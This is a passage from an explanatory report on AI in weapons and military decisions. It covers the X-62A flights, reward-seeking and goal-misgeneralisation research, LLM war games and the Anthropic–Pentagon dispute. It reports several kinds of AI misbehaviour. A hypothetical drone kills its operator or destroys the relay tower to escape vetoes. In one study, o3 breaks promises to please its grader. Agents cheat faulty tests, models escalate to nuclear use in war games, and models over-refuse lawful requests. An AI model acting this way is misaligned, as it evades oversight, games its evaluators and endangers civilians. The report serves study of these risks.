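DARPA and the Air Force next put AI agents in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 with two pilots aboard to monitor it. Nobody had yet trained the simulated agents to follow combat training rules or avoid damaging the jet, according to Defense News (2024). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added rules about the aircraft's structural limits before the live flights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Kohler's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024).

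In September 2023 the X-62A flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began defensively and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other, 20 times as far apart as in the closest simulator passes. The pilots aboard never had to take over. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, DARPA says the AI broke none of the training rules on safety and ethical norms. Since the X-62A flew head-on at its opponent, the rule presumably forbids shooting head-on, not the pass itself.

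Some of the protection came from outside the learned agent. The aircraft's safety trip system can take control away from the agent, and the pilots could also disengage the AI themselves. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the trip system let engineers change an agent and fly the new version within hours. These safeguards make it hard to know how much of the good behaviour the agents had learned. The Air Force also withheld the results of the dogfights, so outsiders can't tell how much of their 2020 advantage the agents kept once they had to obey the rules.

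### The drone that attacked its operator

A more famous example is a story about a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023. In the story, a simulated drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a human gave the final order. According to PolitiFact's account, training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was what counted, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator was using.

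The society added a correction to its website on 2 June, saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* describes how widely the original version had spread by then. Gizmodo quotes Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to, because the outcome was plausible.

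The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone has behaved, but the incentive it describes is real. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator vetoes four of the ten sites it finds. The drone earns 60 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills the operator and destroys every site. A large penalty for killing the operator would discourage that method, but the drone could still earn 100 by destroying the tower that relays the vetoes, because the penalty covers only one way of escaping the veto and the vetoed sites are still worth points.

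A better correction is to give points only for strikes that the operator approved. A drone that silenced its operator would then earn no points. But it would still gain by getting more approvals, for example by making doubtful targets look certain.

A simulated drone could learn by trial and error to attack the operator or the tower only if its designers had modeled them as things it could destroy. The drone would also have to hit one of them by chance and score better afterwards. A small policy that never encountered an operator in training could not learn to do this, but a system with general knowledge might, since it could reason that a veto has to travel over a radio link. The thought experiment is much more relevant to that kind of system than to the drones now flying in Ukraine.

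### Copying what operators did

Designers can avoid writing a reward by training a policy to imitate skilled people. In the dogfights, an agent that copied pilots who follow the 500-foot rule in every recording would probably have kept its distance without anyone writing the rule down. The X-62A's agents instead taught themselves through "billions" of simulations and did not learn from pilots' engagement reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

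A policy trained to imitate operators may make their common mistakes more often than they did, and their occasional mistakes less often. Suppose the recordings show 100 civilian vans at dusk, and operators wrongly fired at 60 of them. A policy that always does what operators most often did would fire at all 100. If the operators had fired at 40, it would fire at none.

Recordings, like strike files, can leave out the reason for a decision. An operator might spare a lorry because someone said over the radio that it belonged to an aid agency. A policy trained only on the video and the operator's control inputs may instead learn to rely on something coincidental, such as the time of day, and more recordings of the same kind would not help.

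If an army trains a policy only on recordings of flights that ended in a hit, the training data contain no examples of an operator deciding to hold fire. Skilled operators also rarely get into bad positions, so the recordings contain few examples of getting out of them. A policy that drifts slightly off course soon encounters views that are not in the recordings, makes a worse choice and drifts further. The usual remedy is to let the policy fly in a simulator while people correct it, and then train it on the corrections. This works for flying, where an expert can see the error at once, but less well for target choice, where the expert may not know what is inside a targeted van either.

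### When the reward was right

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The standard demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any, so the reward matched exactly what the designers wanted.

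In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies, but it would miss the coin and carry on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same points as getting the coin throughout training, so the agent could not have learned the difference from its score. Extensive training doesn't solve this by itself. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, had the same fault after training on 100,000 levels.

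Distribution shift causes this fault, but the result differs from the recognition failures in fog or snow. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but used it to pursue a different goal, whereas an agent that had become worse at the game would have run into the first enemy. In a weapon, skillful pursuit of the wrong goal is more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a drone that has lost its skill mostly misses its targets.

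Suppose designers train a drone in simulation to strike command vehicles. The reward is correct, giving points only for hitting command vehicles and a heavy penalty for hitting anything protected. In every simulated mission, other vehicles gather around the command vehicle, so the policy learns to attack the vehicle at the centre of a group. The drone is then sent to a town, where a dozen cars are parked around a lorry handing out food. It flies well and hits the lorry. This could happen even if its recogniser labelled the lorry correctly, because the policy may have learned to rely on the arrangement of the vehicles and give little weight to the label.

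Testers could catch this by separating the command vehicle from the centre of the group, much as the CoinRun researchers separated the two features in their test. They would place a command vehicle by itself at the edge of a simulated field, put an ordinary lorry at the centre of a group, and watch where the drone went. But somebody has to suspect that the grouping matters before they can design this test. In CoinRun, the suspicious feature was easy to guess because a person can see the whole level at a glance.

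Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest which features a policy is likely to learn to pursue. When they trained an agent to find, say, a red cross and then offered it objects that shared only the colour or only the shape, shape usually had more influence. Agents that learned to pursue one object and then a different one still placed some value on features of the first, even if those features played no part in the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new ones.

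An army that retrained an old policy for a new kind of target could therefore get a mixture of the old and new objectives, and the order of training could change the mixture. The mazes were only eight squares by eight. Both training stages rewarded pursuit, so the study did not test whether a policy retrained to avoid something would remain attracted to its old target. More encouragingly, Brown and Young could predict much of the behaviour from the training history alone, using a model with only a few variables.

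### Models that learn what the grader wants

A language model can learn to seek the approval of whatever scores its answers, a stand-in for the intended goal that was not available to the CoinRun agent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards doing that task.

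A method from July 2026 separates the influence of what a grader rewards from that of what a developer prefers by changing what the model believes about each. The researchers made two copies of one version of OpenAI's o3 model. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Then they gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers did not state what the grader rewarded in the prompt, because a capable model might have recognised the test.

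In a version of o3 from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. Both copies therefore mostly followed the grader rather than the company's leadership. In a version from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the model became much more sensitive to the grader during training. A similar trend appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests that included harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

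All the o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. Not every model trained with rewards seems to develop the habit, either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, but outsiders can check it, which they can't do with the tests on OpenAI's unreleased versions.

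Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues (3 December 2026), examines why some training runs produce reward-seeking and others do not. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One prediction is that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

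*Physics of RL*, an online essay, presents a toy model of the same problem. On each attempt at a task, an AI model either uses a trick specific to that task or reasons about what the grader will reward (reward-seeking). It comes to use the higher-scoring approach more often, and improves at it with use. If there is only one task, the trick can easily dominate. With a thousand tasks, the model practices each trick on only one of them but can practice reward-seeking on them all. Reward-seeking then tends to dominate, provided that it gives some advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the tricks do.

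The essay says that some of its assumptions are unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by one approach does nothing for the other. A commenter also pointed out that thinking about the grader takes effort, which is wasted if the model needs the task-specific skill anyway. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. On this evidence, training can produce reward-seeking in large models, and developers need to test for it rather than assume it is there.

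A reward-seeking system in a weapon might behave well in every trial because it expects to be scored. Højmark and colleagues argue that nothing keeps such a model's behaviour good when no grader is present. A drone without a radio link operates without a grader from launch until impact.

### Whether an image recogniser can have the wrong goal

Sceptics can fairly say that most of this has little to do with present weapons. The drones whose wrecks investigators have described use small image recognisers. A recogniser doesn't plan or represent an operator, let alone a grader, so it can make errors but doesn't have goals.

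The objection is right that neither reward-seeking nor Hamilton's drone illustrates a danger of today's cheap attack drones. It is less convincing about stand-ins, because recognisers learn those too. Højmark and colleagues mention a program meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays that had instead learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. In its training data, the disease was correlated with the hospital, as the coin was with the right-hand wall in CoinRun.

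The recogniser is only one part of the weapon. If engineers connect it to a written rule that steers towards the highest score, the drone as a whole will competently pursue whatever the recogniser mistakes for a tank. To people on the ground, this would look the same as a misgeneralised goal. Engineers would need better images to fix the recogniser, but a different simulation to fix a misgeneralised goal.

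Even an image recogniser has learned values in the modest sense used here. Standard training counts every mislabelled picture equally, so unless someone weights the errors differently, it penalises mistaking an ambulance for an armoured vehicle no more than the reverse. The person who later sets the confidence threshold can correct for this, and that choice is at least visible.

Trained policies have further problems because they act, and because trial and error favours anything that raises the score. Unlike a recogniser, which can't change the pictures it is given, a policy can develop easier ways to earn points, including ways its designers never thought of, such as the head-on attack. The shifting firing threshold is also mainly a problem with policies, since a designer who uses only a recogniser has to specify the threshold. Investigators' accounts of the wrecks mention no trained policy,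 but AlphaDogfight showed in 2020 that the method could produce a very aggressive simulated pilot, and computers have become much faster since.

To seek reward, a system must also have some notion of a grader and be able to work out what the grader would reward. Large language models can do this because their training data includes a great deal about how people train and test language models. If armed forces use these models to help plan attacks, reward-seeking will be a concern.

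### Remedies

Hard constraints are the most dependable remedy where possible. The X-62A's safety trip works because instruments can measure speed, load and the distance to another aircraft, so the limit holds whatever the agent has learned. A boundary on a map works similarly if the drone can determine its position. "Do not hit a protected object" can't be enforced this way, because only the recogniser detects protected objects, and the constraint fails whenever the recogniser does. Individual constraints can also fail when getting round them still earns more reward, as with the ban on killing the operator in Hamilton's story.

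Designers can avoid putting numbers on outcomes, such as deciding whether a wrongful hit should lose 50 points or 500, by having the system learn from human preferences. People watch pairs of simulated or recorded missions and say which they prefer. A second program learns to predict their answers, and its predictions become the reward. This method would probably have helped with Heron's agent, because any pilot watching the recordings would have marked down a pass at 100 feet.

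Learning a reward from people's judgments of missions does not help with harm those people can't see. If reviewers see a van explode on video but miss four out of five mistakes, the learned reward will contain the same gap as the army's records, and the firing threshold will fall in the same way. A system capable of reward-seeking would also have an incentive to make its missions look good on video. Reviewers can also differ widely in the weight they give to civilian deaths, so designers must decide whose preferences to use.

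Varied training is the obvious remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it worked surprisingly well in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that the more often they placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ran past it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins all over the level. This small amount of variety was enough because it changed the coin's position. Varying the colour of the walls while leaving the coin at the end would not have helped.

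This result is in tension with the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking. Moving the coin distinguishes an agent that pursues it from one that heads for the right-hand wall, but an agent that pursues whatever earns points will collect the coin wherever it is placed. Højmark and colleagues make the same argument about large models. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as a model that does what its developers intended, so training does not favour either. For a small drone policy that has no representation of a grader, designers should vary the training as much as they can. For a general agent, they would need to test separately for reward-seeking, because a good average score across many settings would not rule it out.

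*CoinRun* describes another approach. An agent kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any rewards there and, according to its designers, came to pursue the coin. A weapon that did this during a mission would be learning in use, which brings legal difficulties. Engineers could instead let the model learn this way between missions, using footage from the new area, and freeze it again before the next flight.

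A simpler remedy is for designers to set the firing threshold themselves instead of having the system learn it. A learned policy can fly the drone while a separate written rule forbids it to fire when the recogniser's probability is below 83 per cent. The penalty for returning unused then can't lower the threshold. The rule still depends on the recogniser's probabilities being right. It also needs protection from the pressure that produced the penalty, because a commander who is short of drones can rewrite a rule as easily as a reward.

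An army that trains a weapon on its own strike records can partly correct for the wrongful hits its staff miss by raising the penalty for those they identify. If they identify one in five, a penalty of 250 points for each identified case averages 50 points per wrongful hit, which restores the original weight. But the army has to know what share of wrongful hits its staff identify, and it can find that out only by thoroughly investigating a random sample of strikes, including those recorded as successes.

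## Language models in decisions to use force

The recognisers and firing policies described so far each learn one task from data or rewards that their designers chose. A general-purpose language model learns from text on almost every subject, and armed forces usually get it from a company that built it mainly for other customers. Its tendency to recommend or use force is therefore largely a by-product of training for other purposes.

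### How a language model differs from a recogniser

A language model is first trained on text that includes military histories, legal textbooks and thrillers. Its developer then trains it further by rewarding some kinds of answers and discouraging others. Both stages shape the model's dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain situations.

Unlike a recogniser, the model can also issue commands. Software gives it an order in plain language, some reports and a list of permitted commands, such as sending a drone to a location. The model writes a command, a conventional program carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Without retraining, the same model can therefore summarise a report, plan a raid and direct the machines that carry it out.

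Language models can depart from their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgements from their training data, and the risks grow when a model acts with little supervision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these risks among the undisputed facts of a case about Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic.

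A model that is suitably cautious for the public can also be too cautious for government users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that the company trained separate "Claude Gov" models for national security work, partly because the standard version may refuse to handle classified material.

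### Advice, planning and command of drones

A language model that only advises an officer is decision support, while one that selects targets for drones to strike unsupervised is part of an autonomous weapon. A model that plans strikes could be either, depending on what the officer approves. If the officer approves strikes on six particular vehicles and the model only assigns a drone to each, a person has selected the targets. If the officer approves an order to "destroy the vehicles in this valley", the model or the drones will select the targets.

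Nearly all the public evidence concerns advice and planning. The US military began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to an appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says its uses include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record also linked Claude to the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Those reports leave its role unclear. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions.

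The Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026), which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, sets up Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Another project, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations within six months. *AI and the DoD*, a newsletter post by garymarklevin, lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that have since agreed to put their AI on the department's classified networks for "lawful operational use". None of these accounts describes a language model commanding armed drones in combat.

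### Simulated crises

There is no public record of language models deciding on strikes, so researchers have studied their dispositions in war games. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), five models of the time ran eight invented countries over two simulated weeks. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

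In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from 30 options, described without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one.

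| Model | Games reaching tactical nuclear use | Games reaching strategic nuclear threats | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 games, counting its match against itself twice, so 7 per cent is one game. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in that game. Both of GPT-5.2's cases came from the accident rule, which pushed already extreme choices to the maximum.

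GPT-5.2's behavior varied most between scenarios. It reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other details of the story may have contributed to the difference. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

The models also misled their opponents. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Bluffing an enemy is normal in a crisis, so this is not evidence that a model would deceive its own commander.

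### What a war game can and cannot show

War games are good at revealing dispositions that an ordinary trial would miss. An army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious, perhaps too cautious, since it lost all four of those games against other models. It behaved very differently in games with deadlines, and time pressure is common in war.

The percentages do not carry over to real operations. Payne's models played national leaders, and one of the two countries had a risk-taking leader, so some of the aggression may have come from playing the role well. The games also had winners and losers, and a model facing defeat on the last turn had nothing more to lose by escalating. In a real crisis, a model would advise officials, who would decide whether to launch. A model's behaviour as a president is also weak evidence of whether it would fire on a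 van if it controlled a weapon.

A model may also treat a war game as a game and respond differently than it would in a real conflict. In Chupilkin's experiment, one sentence about alignment testing changed what models gave most weight to, which suggests that small cues matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to a war game of this kind greatly reduced escalation. This could help users who want a more cautious adviser, but it may be just as easy to make a model more prone to escalate, including by accident.

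Payne's games had no human players to compare with the models, but Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested in all three experiments, so the findings are better evidence of what to test for than of how current models behave.

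### Refusing unlawful requests and choosing lawful targets

Tests based on IHL are closer to the decisions a weapon would make. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests designed to prompt violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the requests, and three, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent.

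GPT-4o did much worse when it chose the targets itself. In Drinkall's 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o and the two other models tested all attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. A model choosing from a list of targets to win a crisis has to identify an unlawful target without the warning that a request for help in attacking civilians would give.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in WARBENCH, where how often a model refused did not predict how well its plans followed the law. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best legal score but refused only 8.1 per cent of queries. Attacks on protected sites made up 27 per cent of violations in the benchmark, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians another 19 per cent. An army that wants lawful plans has to test the plans themselves, because a high refusal rate could simply mean that a model avoids military subjects.

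### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after disagreeing over who sets the limits on military use of a model. Anthropic's terms for the department had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". The department worked under those terms for more than a year and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

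Hegseth's January memorandum made this general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour follows what people intend.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explains why Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons for now. He accepts partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine and writes that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to national defence. But he argues that today's most capable AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. He adds that the department did not accept Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. The statement gives no error rates,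 so readers have to take much of this on trust, although the results from Drinkall and from Li and colleagues are consistent with his argument.

The department's main argument is that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the American people, as Hegseth said in a post on 27 February that accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael added a technical argument in a four-page memorandum, warning that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department, arguing that a supplier who keeps control over lawful uses creates operational uncertainty.

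The evidence contradicted Michael's technical argument. The District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that its usage terms are only a contract. The argument is stronger when applied to future models. Anthropic shapes each new Claude in training, and Hegseth's memorandum requires the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The department would therefore depend on the company's choices again with every version, though it tests each one before use.

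The two positions overlap more than the public quarrel suggests. If Amodei is right about reliability, the ban on indiscriminate weapons would prohibit many of the uses he refused, so an "any lawful use" clause would not permit them. The two sides disagree about who should judge whether a model is reliable enough. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, but the department has the stronger claim to make the final decision because its commanders are accountable for the attack. The department has not argued, in Hegseth's memorandum or in the parts of Michael's that the courts describe, that present models are good enough for these uses.

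Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and Amodei refused the day before. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the District Court set aside one of the designations, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

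On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation stands for now. Neither ruling decided whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

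### A model that may refuse and one that always obeys

Anthropic's terms restrict what customers agree to do, while a refusal trained into the model operates in the field without any link to the company or access to legal advice. The appeals court's fear of a model shutting down applies mainly to trained refusals.

The best argument for refusals by models is that they could hinder unlawful orders. An officer who wants to massacre a village normally needs other people to carry out the order, and some of them may refuse, as the law requires when an order is plainly criminal. An officer with a fleet of obedient machines wouldn't need those people. A model that refuses would restore part of this check, and the test with 322 requests suggests that models can recognise the most blatant cases.

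Most unlawful orders are harder to recognise. An order to strike the building at certain coordinates may be lawful if the building is a headquarters and unlawful if it is a school. At Minab, where out-of-date information apparently led to the strike on the school, the same target file would have given a model no reason to refuse. Training a model to refuse some orders also does not give it a conscience. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate, so such a model might also refuse to help a soldier avoid carrying out a criminal order.

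A model that can refuse unlawful orders will also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose it receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are plainly unlawful, and refuses 98 per cent of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the rest. It correctly refuses about ten orders and mistakenly refuses about 100, so only about one refusal in eleven is right. If refusals are final, the army loses about 100 lawful missions, some of which may have been protecting its own troops. If refused orders go to a second officer instead, the army has to review about 110 orders and can stop nearly all the unlawful ones. The extra reviews seem worthwhile unless the orders are very urgent.

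One argument for obedience is that it makes a weapon more predictable, and a commander needs to know that an order will produce the same action in training and in combat. This is a good argument against giving a model broad discretion, especially if its behaviour changes with a deadline, as GPT-5.2's did. But an obedient model still has dispositions. An order to "clear the ridge" does not specify how much force to use or what to do about people who run away, so a model that never refuses still has to decide these things. It would also obey an enemy who broke into the control system.

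The argument from command is that a company should not decide the moral grounds on which an army's model refuses orders. Commanders answer for attacks, and voters can remove the government that appoints them, but voters cannot remove the staff who train a model. An army could meet this objection by writing a short list of grounds for refusal itself and requiring the model to state openly which one applies. Refusals would then follow the army's own rules, and officers could plan for them.

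Openness matters because the worst outcome for a commander is a model that appears to comply while doing the job badly. Bot Mutiny quotes a dissent by Judge Karen Henderson that makes a similar distinction between sabotage and a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A reward-seeking model might also refuse in trials but not in combat.

On balance, letting a language model openly refuse orders in a narrow set of cases is better than requiring unconditional obedience, wherever a person can review the refusal in time. The case is harder for a drone without a radio link, because nobody can review its refusal and it may miss a lawful target by holding fire. In an attack on a town, wrongly holding fire is usually a better mistake than wrongly firing. Holding fire is the worse mistake for a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile, but such a gun does not need a language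 model.

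## How errors spread among networked weapons

A language model that directs twenty drones can turn one misread order into twenty wrong strikes. Drones that carry copies of the same recogniser can also make the same mistake without a shared order. How often weapons make mistakes together depends on what they have in common, what information they exchange and how quickly they act on it, so it cannot be worked out from the error rate of a single weapon.

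### One model in many weapons

Suppose three drones film the same vehicle and attack only if at least two classify it as military. Each drone's recogniser is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one drone doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³. The total is about 0.7 per cent, so voting reduces the error rate to about one-seventh of a single drone's.

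If the three drones carry the same frozen model and see the vehicle from the same side in the same light, they will nearly always give the same answer, right or wrong, so the chance of a wrong majority stays near 5 per cent. This is a common-cause failure: several units fail together because they share a model, a data source or a blind spot. Most groups of drones would fall between fully shared and fully independent errors. In the table, part of each drone's 5 per cent error rate comes from a blind spot that all the drones share, and the rest is independent.

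| Share of errors common to all drones | Wrong majority among 3 drones | Wrong majority among 21 drones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | about one in a billion |
| One-fifth | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Four-fifths | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| All | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Adding drones to a majority vote removes only the errors they make independently. If all the drones share one-fifth of their errors, the majority would be wrong 1 per cent of the time even with a thousand drones. Backup systems can also fail from a shared cause. The Fukushima nuclear power station had 13 backup generators when a tsunami hit it in 2011, but the water disabled 12 of them because they were in low-lying areas. Paul Scharre uses this example in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

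When drones share a model, their mistakes tend to happen in the same raids, though the average number of mistakes stays the same. Suppose 100 drones attack in each of many raids, and each has a 5 per cent chance of hitting something protected. If their errors are independent, about five drones per raid will do so on average. In the extreme case where errors are fully shared, all 100 drones hit something protected in about one raid out of 20, and none do in the rest. An army that watched ten of these raids would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

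Scharre argues that human variety protects armies from failures like this, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake. That is broadly right, although soldiers also share training, orders and faulty intelligence.

Variety among drones reduces wrong strikes only if they have to agree before striking. If each of the three drones could attack alone, independent errors would give a 14 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike, compared with 5 per cent for fully shared errors. To get useful variety, an army could combine different kinds of sensor, or models trained on different data. Both cost money and multiply the testing required. Two models with different designs may still make the same mistakes if their training photographs came from the same collection.

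### One report counted several times

Drones that exchange reports can become too confident even if no report is falsified. Suppose one in ten objects in an area is hostile, so the odds that any given object is hostile are 1 to 9. A drone reports an object as hostile, and its software is six times more likely to send this report if the object is hostile than if it is not. This report raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 per cent.

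Suppose the report reaches a second drone directly and again through a relay, and the second drone's software treats the two messages as separate sightings. It multiplies the odds by six twice, which gives 36 to 9, or 80 per cent. A third copy brings the odds to 216 to 9, or 96 per cent, although no sensor has detected the object again. A drone with a firing threshold of 75 per cent would strike after the second copy but not the first. In the same way, an outdated entry copied into three target databases could look like three confirmations.

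The software can't simply ignore a second report, because 80 per cent would be the correct answer if two drones had seen the object and their errors were independent. It has to determine whether two messages come from the same observation, which is especially hard when drones exchange conclusions. One drone sends its estimate to another, which combines it with its own data and sends back the result. If the first drone treats that result as new evidence, the confidence of both drones' estimates can rise with each exchange.

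One remedy is to track where each report came from. Every observation carries a label giving its sensor and time, and the receiving software uses each observation only once. The labels take up space on radio links that an enemy may be jamming, and a drone that sends a combined estimate has to list every observation used in it. Labels also don't prevent errors from a shared model, because two drones with the same blind spot make the same mistake in separate observations, each with its own label.

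The other remedy is to assume that the reports may be related in some unknown way. The best-known method is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. It takes a weighted average of the estimates instead of adding up their evidence. In the example, a similar rule for probabilities would combine any number of 40 per cent estimates into 40 per cent, so duplicates would not change the result. If two drones each locate a vehicle to within about 10 metres and their errors are independent, combining the estimates should reduce the error to about 7 metres, but covariance intersection still gives it as about 10.

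This cautious rule loses useful evidence when sightings are independent. Four independent sightings like those in the example would justify a probability of over 99 per cent, but the rule would leave it at 40 per cent and the drones would never strike. Engineers can reduce this loss by adding up evidence only from sources they have good reason to think are independent, such as a radar and a camera, and averaging the rest.

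### Units that copy one another

Copying decisions can be worse than copying reports. Suppose 21 drones judge the same object one after another. Hostile and harmless objects are equally common, and each drone's own reading is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the drones took a majority vote of their readings, they would be wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time.

Suppose instead that each drone receives only the earlier drones' decisions on whether to attack. If the first two attack, the third should attack too, even if its own reading indicates a harmless target, because two decisions outweigh one reading. The same is true for every later drone. Economists call this an information cascade. If drones follow their own readings whenever the evidence is tied, the group settles on the wrong answer about 6 per cent of the time, some 60 times as often as with pooled readings.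 Each drone's inference is sound given the information it has, but the later readings never influence the outcome. Sending readings instead of decisions would prevent this, as long as the software counts each reading only once.

Agents built on language models also copy one another, and they can copy behaviour that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The agents had instructions not to trick the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

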